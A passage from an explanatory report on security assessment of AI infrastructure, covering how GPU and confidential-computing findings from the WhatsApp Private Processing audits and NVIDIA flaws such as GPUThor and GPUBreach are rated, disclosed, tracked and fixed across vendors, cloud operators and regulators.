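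The Rowhammer record is the most promising because the hardware already counts memory errors when error correction is on. A faulty card produces errors no matter who rents it, whereas a tenant who is hammering memory causes them on one vulnerable card after another, and the next customers on those cards see few or none. A cloud company with thousands of GPUs could search a year of logs for that pattern. The search would miss cards with error correction off, and an attacker could evade it by renting each card under a new name.

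Timing attacks would remain almost invisible. Some need heavy memory traffic, but so do many legitimate AI jobs. A year without an alert would therefore be weak evidence that no one had tried them.

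## Writing and rating findings for engineers

The person who finds a weakness usually can't fix it. Assessors therefore write up each weakness as a finding, with evidence, a rating and a recommended fix, and pass it to the engineers responsible for the code or machines. Those engineers may know little about attestation or GPU memory, and they already have other work.

### One finding, field by field

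TOB-WAPI-1 is the first of the 28 findings in the WhatsApp audit by Hess and colleagues. It concerns ACS, the Meta service that issues the anonymous tokens for Private Processing.

| Field | Entry for TOB-WAPI-1 |
|---|---|
| Title | ACS key rotation can de-anonymize users |
| Severity | Medium |
| Difficulty | Medium |
| Target | Two files in the Android and iPhone apps |
| Description | The app accepts any public key that the token server sends |
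| Exploit scenario | Meta engineers give one person a different key and use it to recognise that person's requests |
| Short-term fix | Make sure that everyone gets the same key |
| Long-term fix | Check other WhatsApp features that use these tokens |
| Status | Resolved |

Severity is the harm an attack could do, and difficulty is how hard the attack would be. Medium difficulty means the attacker has to write an exploit or know the system well. Hess and colleagues gave this attack Medium difficulty, but it needs control of Meta's token server, and their written scale says attacks that need privileged access should be High. They probably chose Medium because their threat model already assumes a hostile insider. An engineer who hasn't read the threat model could easily misunderstand the rating.

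The target is the app, although the misbehaviour would happen on the server. Meta's server is the suspected attacker, so a fix that only the server enforces would protect nobody.

The mechanism in the description is the same as for the gateway's key. The app fetches the token server's key whenever it requests a new token, about once every two days, and can't check whether other people received the same one.

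In the exploit scenario, Meta engineers "write and approve" the change that singles out their victim, then send the victim's requests to a machine they have compromised. Because the people who review the code are part of the attack, an engineer reading the finding can't dismiss it by saying that code review would catch the change.

Hess and colleagues offered three short-term fixes: build the key into the app, derive expiring keys from a fixed one in a way that the app can check, or let Fastly distribute the key. They also warned against publishing a series of changing keys in a public log, because old and new keys would both have to work for a while. During that time, an insider could withhold the new key from one person and recognise them by their use of the old one. An engineer who knew only the goal might well have chosen the public log.

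Meta chose Fastly, and the app now also checks a signature on the key. The same two code changes resolved the similar finding about the gateway's key, so the number of findings isn't a good estimate of the number of repairs.

### From the first meeting to the fix review

Trail of Bits held two calls with Meta before the audit and then met its engineers weekly in February 2025. Such meetings let engineers correct a misunderstanding before it becomes a finding, and start work on a serious flaw without waiting for the report. NCC Group's consultants shared a chat group with Meta's staff throughout their own review.

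On 4 March, Trail of Bits delivered a draft report and presented it to Meta at a readout meeting. A readout is a good time for engineers to question the ratings and agree on who will fix what.

The auditors came back seven weeks later and spent three days checking repairs. In May they spent two more days on four findings, all rated High. These five days of checking were only about a twelfth of the original effort. Hess and colleagues confirmed one more partial repair in August, and the final report is dated 26 August, nearly six months after the readout.

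### Scoring a published flaw

NVIDIA can't hold a readout for every customer, so it publishes a CVSS score with each vulnerability. CVE-2025-23266, the container escape in its toolkit, scored 9.0 out of 10. The vulnerability's record at MITRE lists the eight choices behind this score. CVSS gives most of them a numerical weight:

| Metric | NVIDIA's choice | Meaning | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Adjacent | The attacker starts from a nearby or restricted network | 0.62 |
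| Attack complexity | Low | The attack needs no special conditions | 0.77 |
| Privileges required | Low | An ordinary account is enough | 0.68 |
| User interaction | None | Nobody else has to do anything | 0.85 |
| Scope | Changed | The damage reaches beyond the vulnerable component | Selects the formula |
| Confidentiality | High | The attacker can read everything | 0.56 |
| Integrity | High | The attacker can change everything | 0.56 |
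| Availability | High | The attacker can shut everything down | 0.56 |

The calculation follows NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*:

```
Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.62 × 0.77 × 0.68 × 0.85            = 2.27
Combined loss  = 1 − (1 − 0.56)^3                            = 0.915
Impact         = 7.52 × (0.915 − 0.029)
                 − 3.25 × (0.915 − 0.02)^15                  = 6.05
Score          = 1.08 × (exploitability + impact)            = 8.98
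Rounded up to one decimal place                              = 9.0
```

(The 8.98 comes from the unrounded values.)

The "critical" category starts at 9.0, and changing one choice would move this flaw below it. NVIDIA gave no reason in the record for choosing "adjacent". INCIBE's *Measuring the severity of vulnerabilities* explains that version 3.1 widened "adjacent" to include networks with limited access. But the malicious image runs on the host itself, so a scorer could argue for "local", which has a weight of 0.55. That would lower the score to 8.8, which is rated "high".

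Experts disagree about such choices. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Zscaler, Inc. as of 10/11/2025* (2025) compares the security company Zscaler's scores for its own products with those of NIST's analysts. For CVE-2023-28799, they agreed on only three of the eight metrics. Zscaler rated the attack as complex and requiring an account, while NIST's analyst rated it as simple and requiring no account, but requiring a user to click on something.

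### Severity and urgency

The CVSS base score measures how much damage a flaw could do, whether or not anyone is using it. CISA (2022) offers Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) for deciding how soon to act. The decision depends on whether attackers are using the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, how much control it gives them, and how much essential work and public well-being depend on the affected system.

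The answers lead to one of four decisions. "Track" means installing the fix on the normal schedule, and "Track*" means doing the same while watching more closely for changes. "Attend" means fixing the flaw sooner and involving supervisors. "Act" means fixing it as soon as possible and involving the organisation's leaders.

On 18 July 2025, CISA recorded no exploitation of CVE-2025-23266, judged that attackers couldn't automate it, and rated its technical impact as total. The decision then depends on the system's importance:

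| State of exploitation | Low importance | Medium importance | High importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None known | Track | Track | Track* |
| Public demonstration | Track | Track* | Attend |
| Active attacks | Track | Attend | Act |

With CISA's answers, even an essential system could wait for its normal update, although NVIDIA called the flaw critical. The two results are compatible because NVIDIA scored the damage from a successful attack, while CISA also considered how likely an attack was at that moment.

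CISA's answers can go out of date, and its guide advises analysts to record when they gave each one. By 16 August 2025, the CVE record linked to kidbomb's working reproduction of the attack, but in February 2026 it still contained CISA's July answer of "none". An operator with an essential system should have changed its rating from "Track*" to "Attend" without waiting for CISA to update its entry.

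The answer on automation may also be wrong for a particular operator. According to CISA, one effective barrier, such as a login, is enough for a "no". A GPU cloud where anyone can open an account and run an image arguably has no such barrier. Changing the answer to "yes" gives "Attend" for an essential system even before a public demonstration. The CVSS score was a better guide to urgency for that cloud than CISA's default answers, though the normal update schedule was reasonable for a company that builds all its own images.

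### Two teams' ratings of the same flaws

Private audits often use simpler ratings, but these aren't necessarily easier to compare. Here are the ratings for the seven flaws that both WhatsApp audits reported, including the probable match on message length:

| Flaw | Severity, Hess and colleagues | Difficulty, Hess and colleagues | Overall risk, Bakos Lang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta supplied the gateway's key | Medium | Medium | Medium |
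| The app trusted the reported firmware version | High | High | Low |
| The app accepted any suitable AMD chip | High | Medium | Low |
| The measurement left out a settings file | High | Medium | Low |
| The app didn't check the type of log entry | High | Medium | Low |
| Log signatures didn't expire | Informational | Not applicable | Medium |
| Message length was visible | Low | High | Informational |

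NCC Group gave a Low rating to all four flaws that Trail of Bits rated High. A company with only NCC Group's report might have fixed them last.

Much of the gap comes from the firms' rating scales. Trail of Bits reports difficulty separately from severity, so a flaw can be rated High even if it is very hard to exploit. NCC Group combines impact and exploitability in one overall rating, which is lower when an attack is difficult.

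Both teams thought an attack exploiting the unchecked firmware version would do great harm but be hard to carry out. NCC Group's written definition of Medium includes a large-scale breach that is difficult to exploit, which seems to fit this flaw. The scales therefore explain the drop from High to Medium, but NCC Group's consultants used their own judgement in rating the flaw Low.

The scales can't explain the disagreement about expiry. Counting difficulty should have lowered NCC Group's rating, but it was higher than Trail of Bits'. Bakos Lang and colleagues gave this flaw the same High impact and Low exploitability as the firmware flaw, yet rated it Medium overall. At least six of their findings have that combination, and the other five are Low. Their method allows for "other relevant factors", but they don't say which ones raised this rating. They did note that a change to the app can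 take up to three months to reach users, which would give an attacker a long time to use an old version.

Hess and colleagues probably chose Informational because missing expiry dates do no harm until someone finds a flaw in an old version of the service. The firmware check also matters only if old firmware is flawed, but they could already point to a known flaw in AMD's firmware.

NCC Group's Medium rating is more convincing because both teams had just found flaws in the service's own VMs. After Meta fixed them, an insider would want to bring back any flawed version that Cloudflare had already signed.

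For the settings file, NCC Group rated even the impact Low, because it assumed a milder attack than Trail of Bits did. An engineer who sees only "Low" or "High" can't tell which of these reasons led to the rating, so the ticket should also include the impact, the difficulty and the assumed attacker.

### What Meta fixed

Hess and colleagues counted 16 findings as resolved, 4 as partly resolved and 8 as unresolved:

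| Severity | Resolved | Partly resolved | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Medium | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Low | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Informational | 5 | 2 | 5 |

Bakos Lang and colleagues counted 16 of their 21 findings as fixed, 1 as not fixed and 4 as accepted risks. Meta fixed all 3 Medium findings and 13 of the 18 with lower ratings.

More serious findings were therefore more likely to get fixed, but this doesn't show that the ratings caused the repairs. Meta had both reports, so it may have fixed a flaw that NCC Group rated Low because Trail of Bits had rated it High. The work and overhead a fix involved probably mattered too. Meta resolved one Informational finding by adding a few kernel settings. NCC Group's recommended method for hiding message lengths would have made messages about 12 per cent larger on average, and Meta decided the risk was too small to justify the work.

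Two audits of one product are a small sample. A useful study of repairs would record the severity of each finding, the cost of fixing it, and the team's priorities, which mattered in the Dutch interviews on threat modeling.

The totals are also hard to compare because the two companies use different status labels. Trail of Bits has no label for an accepted risk, so it lists the visible message length as "unresolved", while the other company lists it as "risk accepted", although Meta gave both almost the same reply.

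The labels also depend on when a finding is reviewed. In April, NCC Group marked the finding about AMD chips as not fixed because Meta had only planned a public log of its approved processors, though NCC Group expected the plan to solve the problem completely. Trail of Bits later checked the log and called the flaw partly resolved, since the log couldn't prove that nobody had tampered with a processor before Meta registered it.

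Even among findings marked "fixed," some repairs can be stronger than others. On 10 April, NCC Group accepted a 90-day limit on log signatures. About two weeks later, Trail of Bits recorded a three-week limit for VM images and still suggested shortening it.

News coverage can omit these distinctions. CyberInsider (2026) reported that Meta had addressed all the issues before release, but eight of Trail of Bits' findings were still unresolved. The claim is true only if a written reply counts as addressing an issue.

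### Accepting a risk

An organisation accepts a risk when it knows about a flaw, decides not to fix it for now and takes responsibility for the consequences. The flaw remains just as dangerous, so the quality of the decision depends on the reason for it.

Meta gave one of its better reasons when NCC Group found that a VM stored its private key unencrypted and recommended keeping the key in a separate protected module. Meta replied that the key existed only in memory and for a short time, both of which a reviewer can check. Meta later tied each certificate to a single request, which reduces what a thief could do with the key.

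Meta also kept a version of OpenSSL with a known timing flaw, because the newest version was much slower and nobody had shown a relevant way to exploit the flaw. That was reasonable at the time, but one new paper could make it wrong. The record of such a decision should therefore list what would reopen it.

Meta's replies to the eight unresolved Trail of Bits findings are weaker in this respect. For three, it described a change it intended to make, such as moving to encryption that resists quantum computers. For the other five, it mostly relied on existing protections or promised to keep watching. None of the eight includes a date.

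The person who signs should have the authority to pay for the repair and be accountable for any harm the decision causes. The engineer who would do the repair is a poor choice, because signing saves them work. The assessor can explain the risk but shouldn't sign either, because they don't run the service. The signed record needs to include the reason for the decision, a review date and the reviewer's name.

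It also matters who would suffer the loss. In the invented example of the law firms' server, the operator's director can accept a risk to the operator's own weights. A risk to Ash's contracts falls mainly on Ash, so the operator should ask Ash before accepting it. Meta can't ask every WhatsApp user, but publishing the audits at least lets outsiders examine its reasons for accepting a risk.

### Flaws that span several layers

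The target field can make a problem look smaller than it is. TOB-WAPI-9 lists one file as its target, in the WhatsApp app, which checks whether a VM has the right AMD protections switched on. Hess and colleagues wanted the app to require several more protections, including one that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor and one that blocks measurements of the processor's power use.

Changing that file alone would have broken the service. The virtualisation software on Meta's servers didn't support most of these protections, so a stricter app would have rejected every VM. Meta switched off simultaneous multithreading, which lets two programs share a processor core, on the servers themselves. It is working with its suppliers on the rest, so the finding is only partly resolved.

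Ownership is harder still when no single company controls all the layers. Suppose an assessor shows that Birch's scanner can use the GPUBreach attack to take over the law firms' server. NVIDIA could blame the memory, and the cloud company could blame NVIDIA's driver. The operator promised Ash that its contracts would stay secret, so the operator should own the finding as a whole and open a separate ticket for each layer:

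| Layer | Who can make the change | Change | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | Cloud company | Switch on error correction | Read the setting on the running server |
| Driver | NVIDIA | Check the length of every message from the GPU | Send a false length from a simulated GPU and expect the driver to reject it |
| Containers | Operator | Give each firm its own virtual machine and GPU | Start from a compromised scanner and look for the other firm's files |
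| Serving code | Operator | Refuse to load the model if error correction is off | Switch it off on a spare server and expect the start to fail |

Each ticket can close when its own test passes, but the finding should stay open until the whole attack fails, because the attack may still work after four separate repairs.

Each team also needs the flaw described in terms that team uses. A memory specialist might report an uncorrectable double-bit error, but the serving team needs to know that the GPU may stop and that every request in progress will then fail.

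Ratings don't always carry over between layers. Security teams often give a timing flaw a low priority if the attacker has to be on the same machine. But for a confidential VM, the suspected attacker is the host, which is always on the same machine. Hess and colleagues therefore recommended that the team running Meta's TEEs set its own priorities for such flaws instead of using the company-wide ones.

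### Tickets, tests and design rules

A later update can undo a fix, so each closed ticket should have a regression test, which checks automatically that the old flaw hasn't returned. For the WhatsApp service that started even when its model files failed their check, the test should confirm that a failed check keeps the main program from starting. One line of the service's configuration made the check run before the main program, but it controlled only the order. Another line should have stopped the main program if the check failed, but the tool that built the VM image ignored it.

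An engineer reading that file would have believed the protection worked. A useful test therefore has to build the real image, alter a model file and verify that the service does not start. After Meta's fix, Hess and colleagues confirmed that the main program no longer started when a check failed.

Some findings need continuous monitoring. The WhatsApp app could write tokens and parts of the server's replies to logs that authorised Meta engineers could search. Hess and colleagues recommended searching the logs automatically for such data and alerting both the security team and the team that owns the log. They also suggested running the same searches on every proposed code change and marking suspicious lines, so the author could fix them before anyone used the code. Meta replied that it was continuously improving its detection and that it relied on code review and on collecting little data,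 but the finding stayed unresolved.

A finding can also become a design rule. The service's log filter let a line leave the protected VM if it contained an approved tag. Bakos Lang and colleagues noticed that a filter looking for "ALLOWED_TAG" would also release a line marked "DEFINITELY_NOT_ALLOWED_TAG". Meta's developers happened to put their tags in square brackets, which prevents this mistake, but nothing required them to. Meta added the format to its documentation and made the filter check at startup that every approved tag uses it, so a developer who hasn't read the documentation can't add an unsafe tag by accident.

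## Passing findings between researchers, chip vendors and cloud operators

Meta owned the code its auditors criticised, so its engineers could fix most of it themselves. A GPU flaw involves more companies. Researchers report it to the chip vendor, but cloud companies have to change the settings on their servers, and customers have to decide whether to keep renting those servers.

### From a private report to a public bulletin

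Most researchers follow coordinated disclosure, which means telling the vendor in private and publishing after an agreed time. It usually goes like this:

1. The researchers write to the vendor's product security incident response team (PSIRT), which tries to reproduce the flaw.
2. Both sides agree on an embargo, a period in which nobody publishes anything. The vendor uses it to prepare a fix.
3. The vendor publishes a security bulletin with the affected versions, the fix and a CVE number for each flaw.
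4. The researchers publish their paper, and sometimes their attack code.

Government agencies copy the CVE number into their own warnings, and an operator's scanner uses it to report which machines need the fix.

The usual embargo is 90 days, but vendors sometimes want longer. Quarkslab reported its flaws in NVIDIA's driver on 18 June 2025. According to a timeline mustache_kimono quoted in the forum discussion *A kernel stack use-after-free*, NVIDIA asked Quarkslab to wait until mid-January 2026, about seven months after the report. Quarkslab kept to its deadline of 23 September but offered another 30 days if NVIDIA explained which products had the flaws. A long embargo helps customers only if nobody else finds the flaw in the meantime, because customers can't take precautions against a flaw they don't know about.

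### Two embargoes without a patch

The GPUThor attack, which defeats error correction (ECC) on some NVIDIA cards, had a longer embargo than usual:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the report |
|---|---|---|
| 29 April | The researchers report GPUThor to NVIDIA | 0 |
| 21 August | NVIDIA publishes a security notice | 114 |
| 25 August | The researchers publish their paper | 118 |
| 15 November | Planned release of the attack code | 200 |

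The April date comes from CyberInsider (2026) and the others from The Next Web. It is unclear whether the code came out on schedule.

The researchers say that only new hardware can fully fix the problem, so this embargo couldn't end with a patch. The embargo did give NVIDIA time to write its advice. The researchers also told Google, Microsoft and AWS, giving them time to check their settings before the attack became public. Smaller cloud companies and university clusters don't appear to have had the same warning. Telling them would have made a leak more likely, but some of them rent out or share the same kinds of card.

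The researchers held back their code for 82 days after publishing the paper, which gave everyone else some time to respond. This was only partial protection, because a skilled attacker could write their own code from the method described in the paper.

Lin and colleagues, the same university team, reported GPUBreach to NVIDIA on 11 November 2025. They then told the same three cloud companies and helped reproduce the attack and look for defences. NVIDIA said it might update its existing Rowhammer notice, according to CyberInsider. When the attack became public in April 2026, NVIDIA had neither published a new notice nor assigned a CVE, according to the security blog HackingPassion.

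Google paid the researchers a bounty. HackingPassion gives the amount as $600 and calls it an insult. Google makes neither the card nor its driver, so it may have considered only the risk to its own services. NVIDIA runs a disclosure programme that it describes as "without bounties" and a separate public programme that offers $150 to $15,000, depending on the flaw's severity and tier. University researchers can publish a paper whatever the reward, but a freelancer who can't live on the bounties may look for flaws elsewhere or sell them to someone who wants to exploit them.

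### Notices without a CVE

NVIDIA's *PSIRT Policies* probably explain why GPUThor had no CVE when it became public. NVIDIA assigns a CVE when an issue in its product code has been resolved and customers need to download the fix. GPUThor is unresolved, the weakness is in the memory chips rather than NVIDIA's code, and there is no fix to download. The rule isn't obvious to customers. In the NVIDIA forum thread *Vulnerability information about Jetson Series*, a customer asked whether flaws in the company's products always get a CVE. The reply pointed to the policy page without saying yes or no.

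The rule also leaves a gap for ordinary software flaws. GPUBreach takes over the host by exploiting NVIDIA's driver, which lacks checks that NVIDIA can add. Under the rule, such flaws get a number only after NVIDIA fixes them. Until then, customers are at risk and have no number to look up.

NVIDIA's *Security Notice* (2025), published after the first Rowhammer attack on a GPU, calls the problem an "industry-wide DRAM issue". That is a fair description of the cause, but customers buy the card from NVIDIA and can't replace its memory chips. NVIDIA is also best placed to say which cards are vulnerable.

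A vulnerability can have a CVE number without having a fix. CVE-2021-42114 covers Blacksmith, a Rowhammer attack on ordinary DDR4 memory, and Ray's open job interface has a CVE but no fixed version. GPUThor could therefore have been given a number too, which would have let operators' tools flag the affected cards even without a patch.

Without one, operators depend on somebody reading the notice. On 26 August, five days after NVIDIA published the notice, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-849)* (2026) listed three NVIDIA product lines with vulnerabilities, but not the four RTX cards. The centre may have warned about the cards elsewhere, but an operator who relied on this advisory would have missed GPUThor.

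Old advice causes a similar problem. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) quotes a 2025 notice in which NVIDIA said researchers had shown that ECC "mitigates the Rowhammer problem". This was true of the attack known at the time. An operator who switched on ECC and closed the ticket in 2025 needed to reopen it in August 2026, but the new advice came in a separate notice with a different number.

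### Advisories that software can read

A large operator can't check every bulletin by hand against thousands of machines. The Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF) is a standard file format that lets software do this. A CSAF file lists products, flaws and the status of each product for each flaw. Software compares the listed products with the operator's inventory and reports any matches.

A Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) statement tells customers whether a flaw affects a particular product. Companies can send it as a CSAF file. It uses four statuses, which would apply to flaws in this field as follows:

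| Status | Example |
|---|---|
| Affected | An RTX A6000, for GPUThor |
| Not affected | Red Hat's AI product, for CVE-2025-23267, because of the mode and version it uses |
| Fixed | Version 1.17.8 of NVIDIA's container toolkit, for CVE-2025-23266 |
| Under investigation | An NVIDIA A10, for GPUThor, because it has the same type of memory but no confirmed bit flips |

The VEX status "not affected" can save the most work. Scanners usually raise an alarm when they find a flawed library, even if the product never runs the flawed part. A VEX statement with this status gives the customer a checkable reason to ignore the alarm.

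These files also show how slowly companies can pass on security information. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, hosts a copy of a German government CSAF file that links to an NVIDIA bulletin of 24 July 2025. Dell published its advisory a day later and Lenovo published its own on 13 August, so a customer who relied on Lenovo would have heard 20 days after NVIDIA's bulletin.

CSAF doesn't require a CVE either. It accepts a vendor's own number and has a category for flaws with no available fix, so NVIDIA could describe GPUThor under its notice number, 5873. But tools that look up flaws by CVE would still skip the entry. The danger also depends on whether ECC and the IOMMU are on. Operators can't tell that from a product name, so their inventories would have to record both settings for every machine.

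NVIDIA began publishing its bulletins on GitHub in CSAF and two other formats on 1 October 2026, with more product lines to follow. Its announcement says both that it will "only" publish them there and that it will keep posting copies on its website, so operators should probably watch both for now. The announcement covers bulletins, but NVIDIA disclosed GPUThor in a different type of document, a notice. If it leaves notices out, software that reads the GitHub files will still miss the notice about the next attack of this kind.

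### What OSG told its sites

The research computing network OSG had to turn this information into instructions for the institutions that run its machines. It wrote to them about GPUBreach in April and about GPUThor in August:

| Subject | OSG's *HIGH GPUBreach Vulnerability* (2026) | OSG's *NVIDIA GPUThor Rowhammer Security Guidance* (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| ECC | Switch it on if the card supports it | Switch it on, but don't treat it as a complete defence |
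| IOMMU | Not mentioned | Check that it is on and working |
| Driver | Keep it up to date | An update alone isn't enough |
| Sharing | Avoid sharing GPUs between tenants | Review how users share GPUs |
| Inventory | Not mentioned | List the card models and their memory types |

The April advice on drivers was hard to act on. OSG said nobody had yet confirmed a patch, so a site that installed the newest driver would not know whether it fixed the vulnerability.

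The August letter was more specific and went out on the day the paper appeared. OSG noted that its pool had previously included two other cards with GDDR6 memory, the A10 and the RTX 2080 Ti, and that NVIDIA hadn't confirmed either as vulnerable. Naming the cards is more useful than a general warning because sites can check whether they have them. The RTX 2080 Ti is a gaming card, and most gaming cards don't offer ECC, so a site that has one may be unable to follow the main advice. Its safest option would be to give the card only to users it trusts, but that is hard to do on a network that exists to run other people's jobs.

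Other research networks got the news second-hand. OSG alerted its European counterpart to GPUBreach, and EGI SVG's *HIGH risk GPUBreach vulnerability* (2026) appeared nine days after OSG's letter. It has its own reference number but "N/A" for both the CVE and the CVSS score, so a site that received both letters would have to work out from the text that they described the same attack. EGI SVG also treated GDDR6 memory as the sign of a problematic card, which was a sensible precaution, although the researchers had demonstrated GPUBreach only on the RTX A6000. In 2025, IUCC's *Nvidia warns its GPUs*, a message to an academic computing mailing list, passed on NVIDIA's first notice by quoting a news article.

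Members of these networks received the warning without a CVE because people who knew each other forwarded it. A small company that rents out a few GPUs may not belong to any such network.

### More reports than repairs

Even flaws with CVEs can be overlooked when there are many of them. On 30 September 2026, NVIDIA published advisories covering 114, according to Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026). The GPU display driver accounted for 98, of which 63 were rated high and 35 medium. One driver update can fix many flaws at once, but the more it fixes, the more work it takes an operator to find the few that matter most to it and decide how urgent the update is. The South Korean provider NHN Cloud said in December that intruders had breached one of its hypervisors through NVIDIA driver flaws, but it didn't say which flaws, according to ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door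 to NHN Cloud’s Hypervisor* (2026). Other operators therefore can't tell whether they have already installed the fix.

Software maintainers have a larger backlog. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that AI has found. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 217 entries marked as fixed and 4,866 more that had been sent to maintainers. Only about 4 per cent of these were marked as fixed.

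The share could be low even if the reports were good and the maintainers careful, because some reports may have been only days old and a maintainer can fix a flaw without anyone updating the ledger. The count also doesn't separate dangerous flaws from trivial ones. A better measure would be how many of one month's serious reports had a fix 90 days later.

A backlog also undermines the embargo. Suppose a project receives 50 valid reports a week and can fix 20, in the order they arrive. A report that arrives after *t* weeks has 50*t* reports ahead of it. The team finishes those 2.5*t* weeks after the start, so the new report waits 1.5*t* weeks. From the ninth week onwards, new reports wait more than 90 days. If finders keep to the usual 90-day deadline, they will publish flaws that have no fix.

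Fixing the worst flaws first would help, and so would including a tested patch with each report. Longer embargoes would give the team more time for each flaw, but the queue would keep growing as long as reports arrived faster than the team could fix the flaws.

### The case for publishing threat models

A bulletin describes one flaw, while a threat model describes what the whole product is supposed to withstand. Kohnfelder and Shostack argue that vendors should publish their threat models so that customers don't have to guess. Their argument has four main premises:

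1. Customers mean different things by "secure", so they can judge a product only if they know which threats its designers considered.
2. The vendor should already have this information. Outsiders have to reconstruct it, and even the source code doesn't record every decision or operating procedure.
3. If a threat model exists, preparing it for publication takes relatively little work.
4. A threat model explains how a product is protected and not how to break it, so publication helps customers much more than attackers.

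The second premise is the strongest for AI hardware, because so much GPU firmware is closed. The third is true only of companies that have a usable document, and many developers in the interview studies had none. Kohnfelder and Shostack accept that companies without one would have more work to do, but think the work would improve the product anyway.

Critics usually object to the fourth premise, saying that a public threat model helps attackers by showing which threats the vendor decided not to address. Kohnfelder and Shostack reply that if a threat model would help an attacker, it has probably exposed a real vulnerability, which the vendor should fix rather than hide. They add that determined attackers work out this information for themselves. Iran presumably kept the details of its Natanz nuclear site secret, but this didn't prevent the Stuxnet cyberattack on it.

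A cloud company can't repair a flaw in the memory chips of its RTX A6000s, and a public list of the machines with ECC off would save an attacker some searching. But the company can publish its security assumptions without that list. If its threat model had said "we rely on ECC to repair changed bits", customers could have seen in August that GPUThor had broken that assumption, with or without a CVE.

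Kohnfelder and Shostack would also allow staff names, links to internal tickets and trade secrets to be redacted, and would add any background that an outsider needs. They would keep the threats that the product already handles, because otherwise customers can't tell whether anyone considered them. They warn that leaving out a real threat that the product doesn't protect against gives attackers "a good hint", since a careful reader may notice the gap.

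The evidence for their case is still limited. They list examples from companies such as Apple, Google and Meta but did no formal survey, and the companies that publish are probably the ones with good threat models. They hope researchers will eventually measure the effects and costs of publishing.

Kohnfelder and Shostack also expect the law to settle much of the argument over publishing threat models. From late 2027, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to include a risk assessment in a product's technical documentation. Manufacturers must keep this documentation ready for the authorities, but the Act doesn't make them publish it, so Kohnfelder and Shostack go too far when they call the rule "tantamount to requiring" a public threat model. Customers are entitled to a shorter set of information, including any foreseeable use that could create significant security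 risks.

### Reporting duties in the European Union

Another part of the Act took effect on 11 September 2026. Under Article 14, a manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must report it to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency:

| Deadline | Report |
|---|---|
| 24 hours after learning of the exploitation | An early warning |
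| 72 hours after learning of it | General information about the product, the flaw and any protective measures |
| 14 days after a fix or other protection is available | A final report on the flaw, its severity and its effects |

Severe security incidents that affect a product have the same first two deadlines, and the final report is due a month after the second. The manufacturer must also inform the affected users, where appropriate in a machine-readable format, for which CSAF would be an obvious choice.

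The duty covers products already on the market, including older graphics cards. It applies to manufacturers, while cloud companies have separate reporting duties under another EU law, NIS2.

GPUThor alone didn't trigger the reporting duty, because researchers attacking their own machines don't count as malicious exploitation. If criminals used it on a customer's RTX A6000, NVIDIA would probably have 24 hours to send a warning once it had reliable evidence. The lack of a CVE or a patch wouldn't excuse NVIDIA, since the Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that a cyber threat can exploit. But NVIDIA would first have to learn of the attack, and a cloud company that saw only a rise in memory errors might replace the card without telling anyone.
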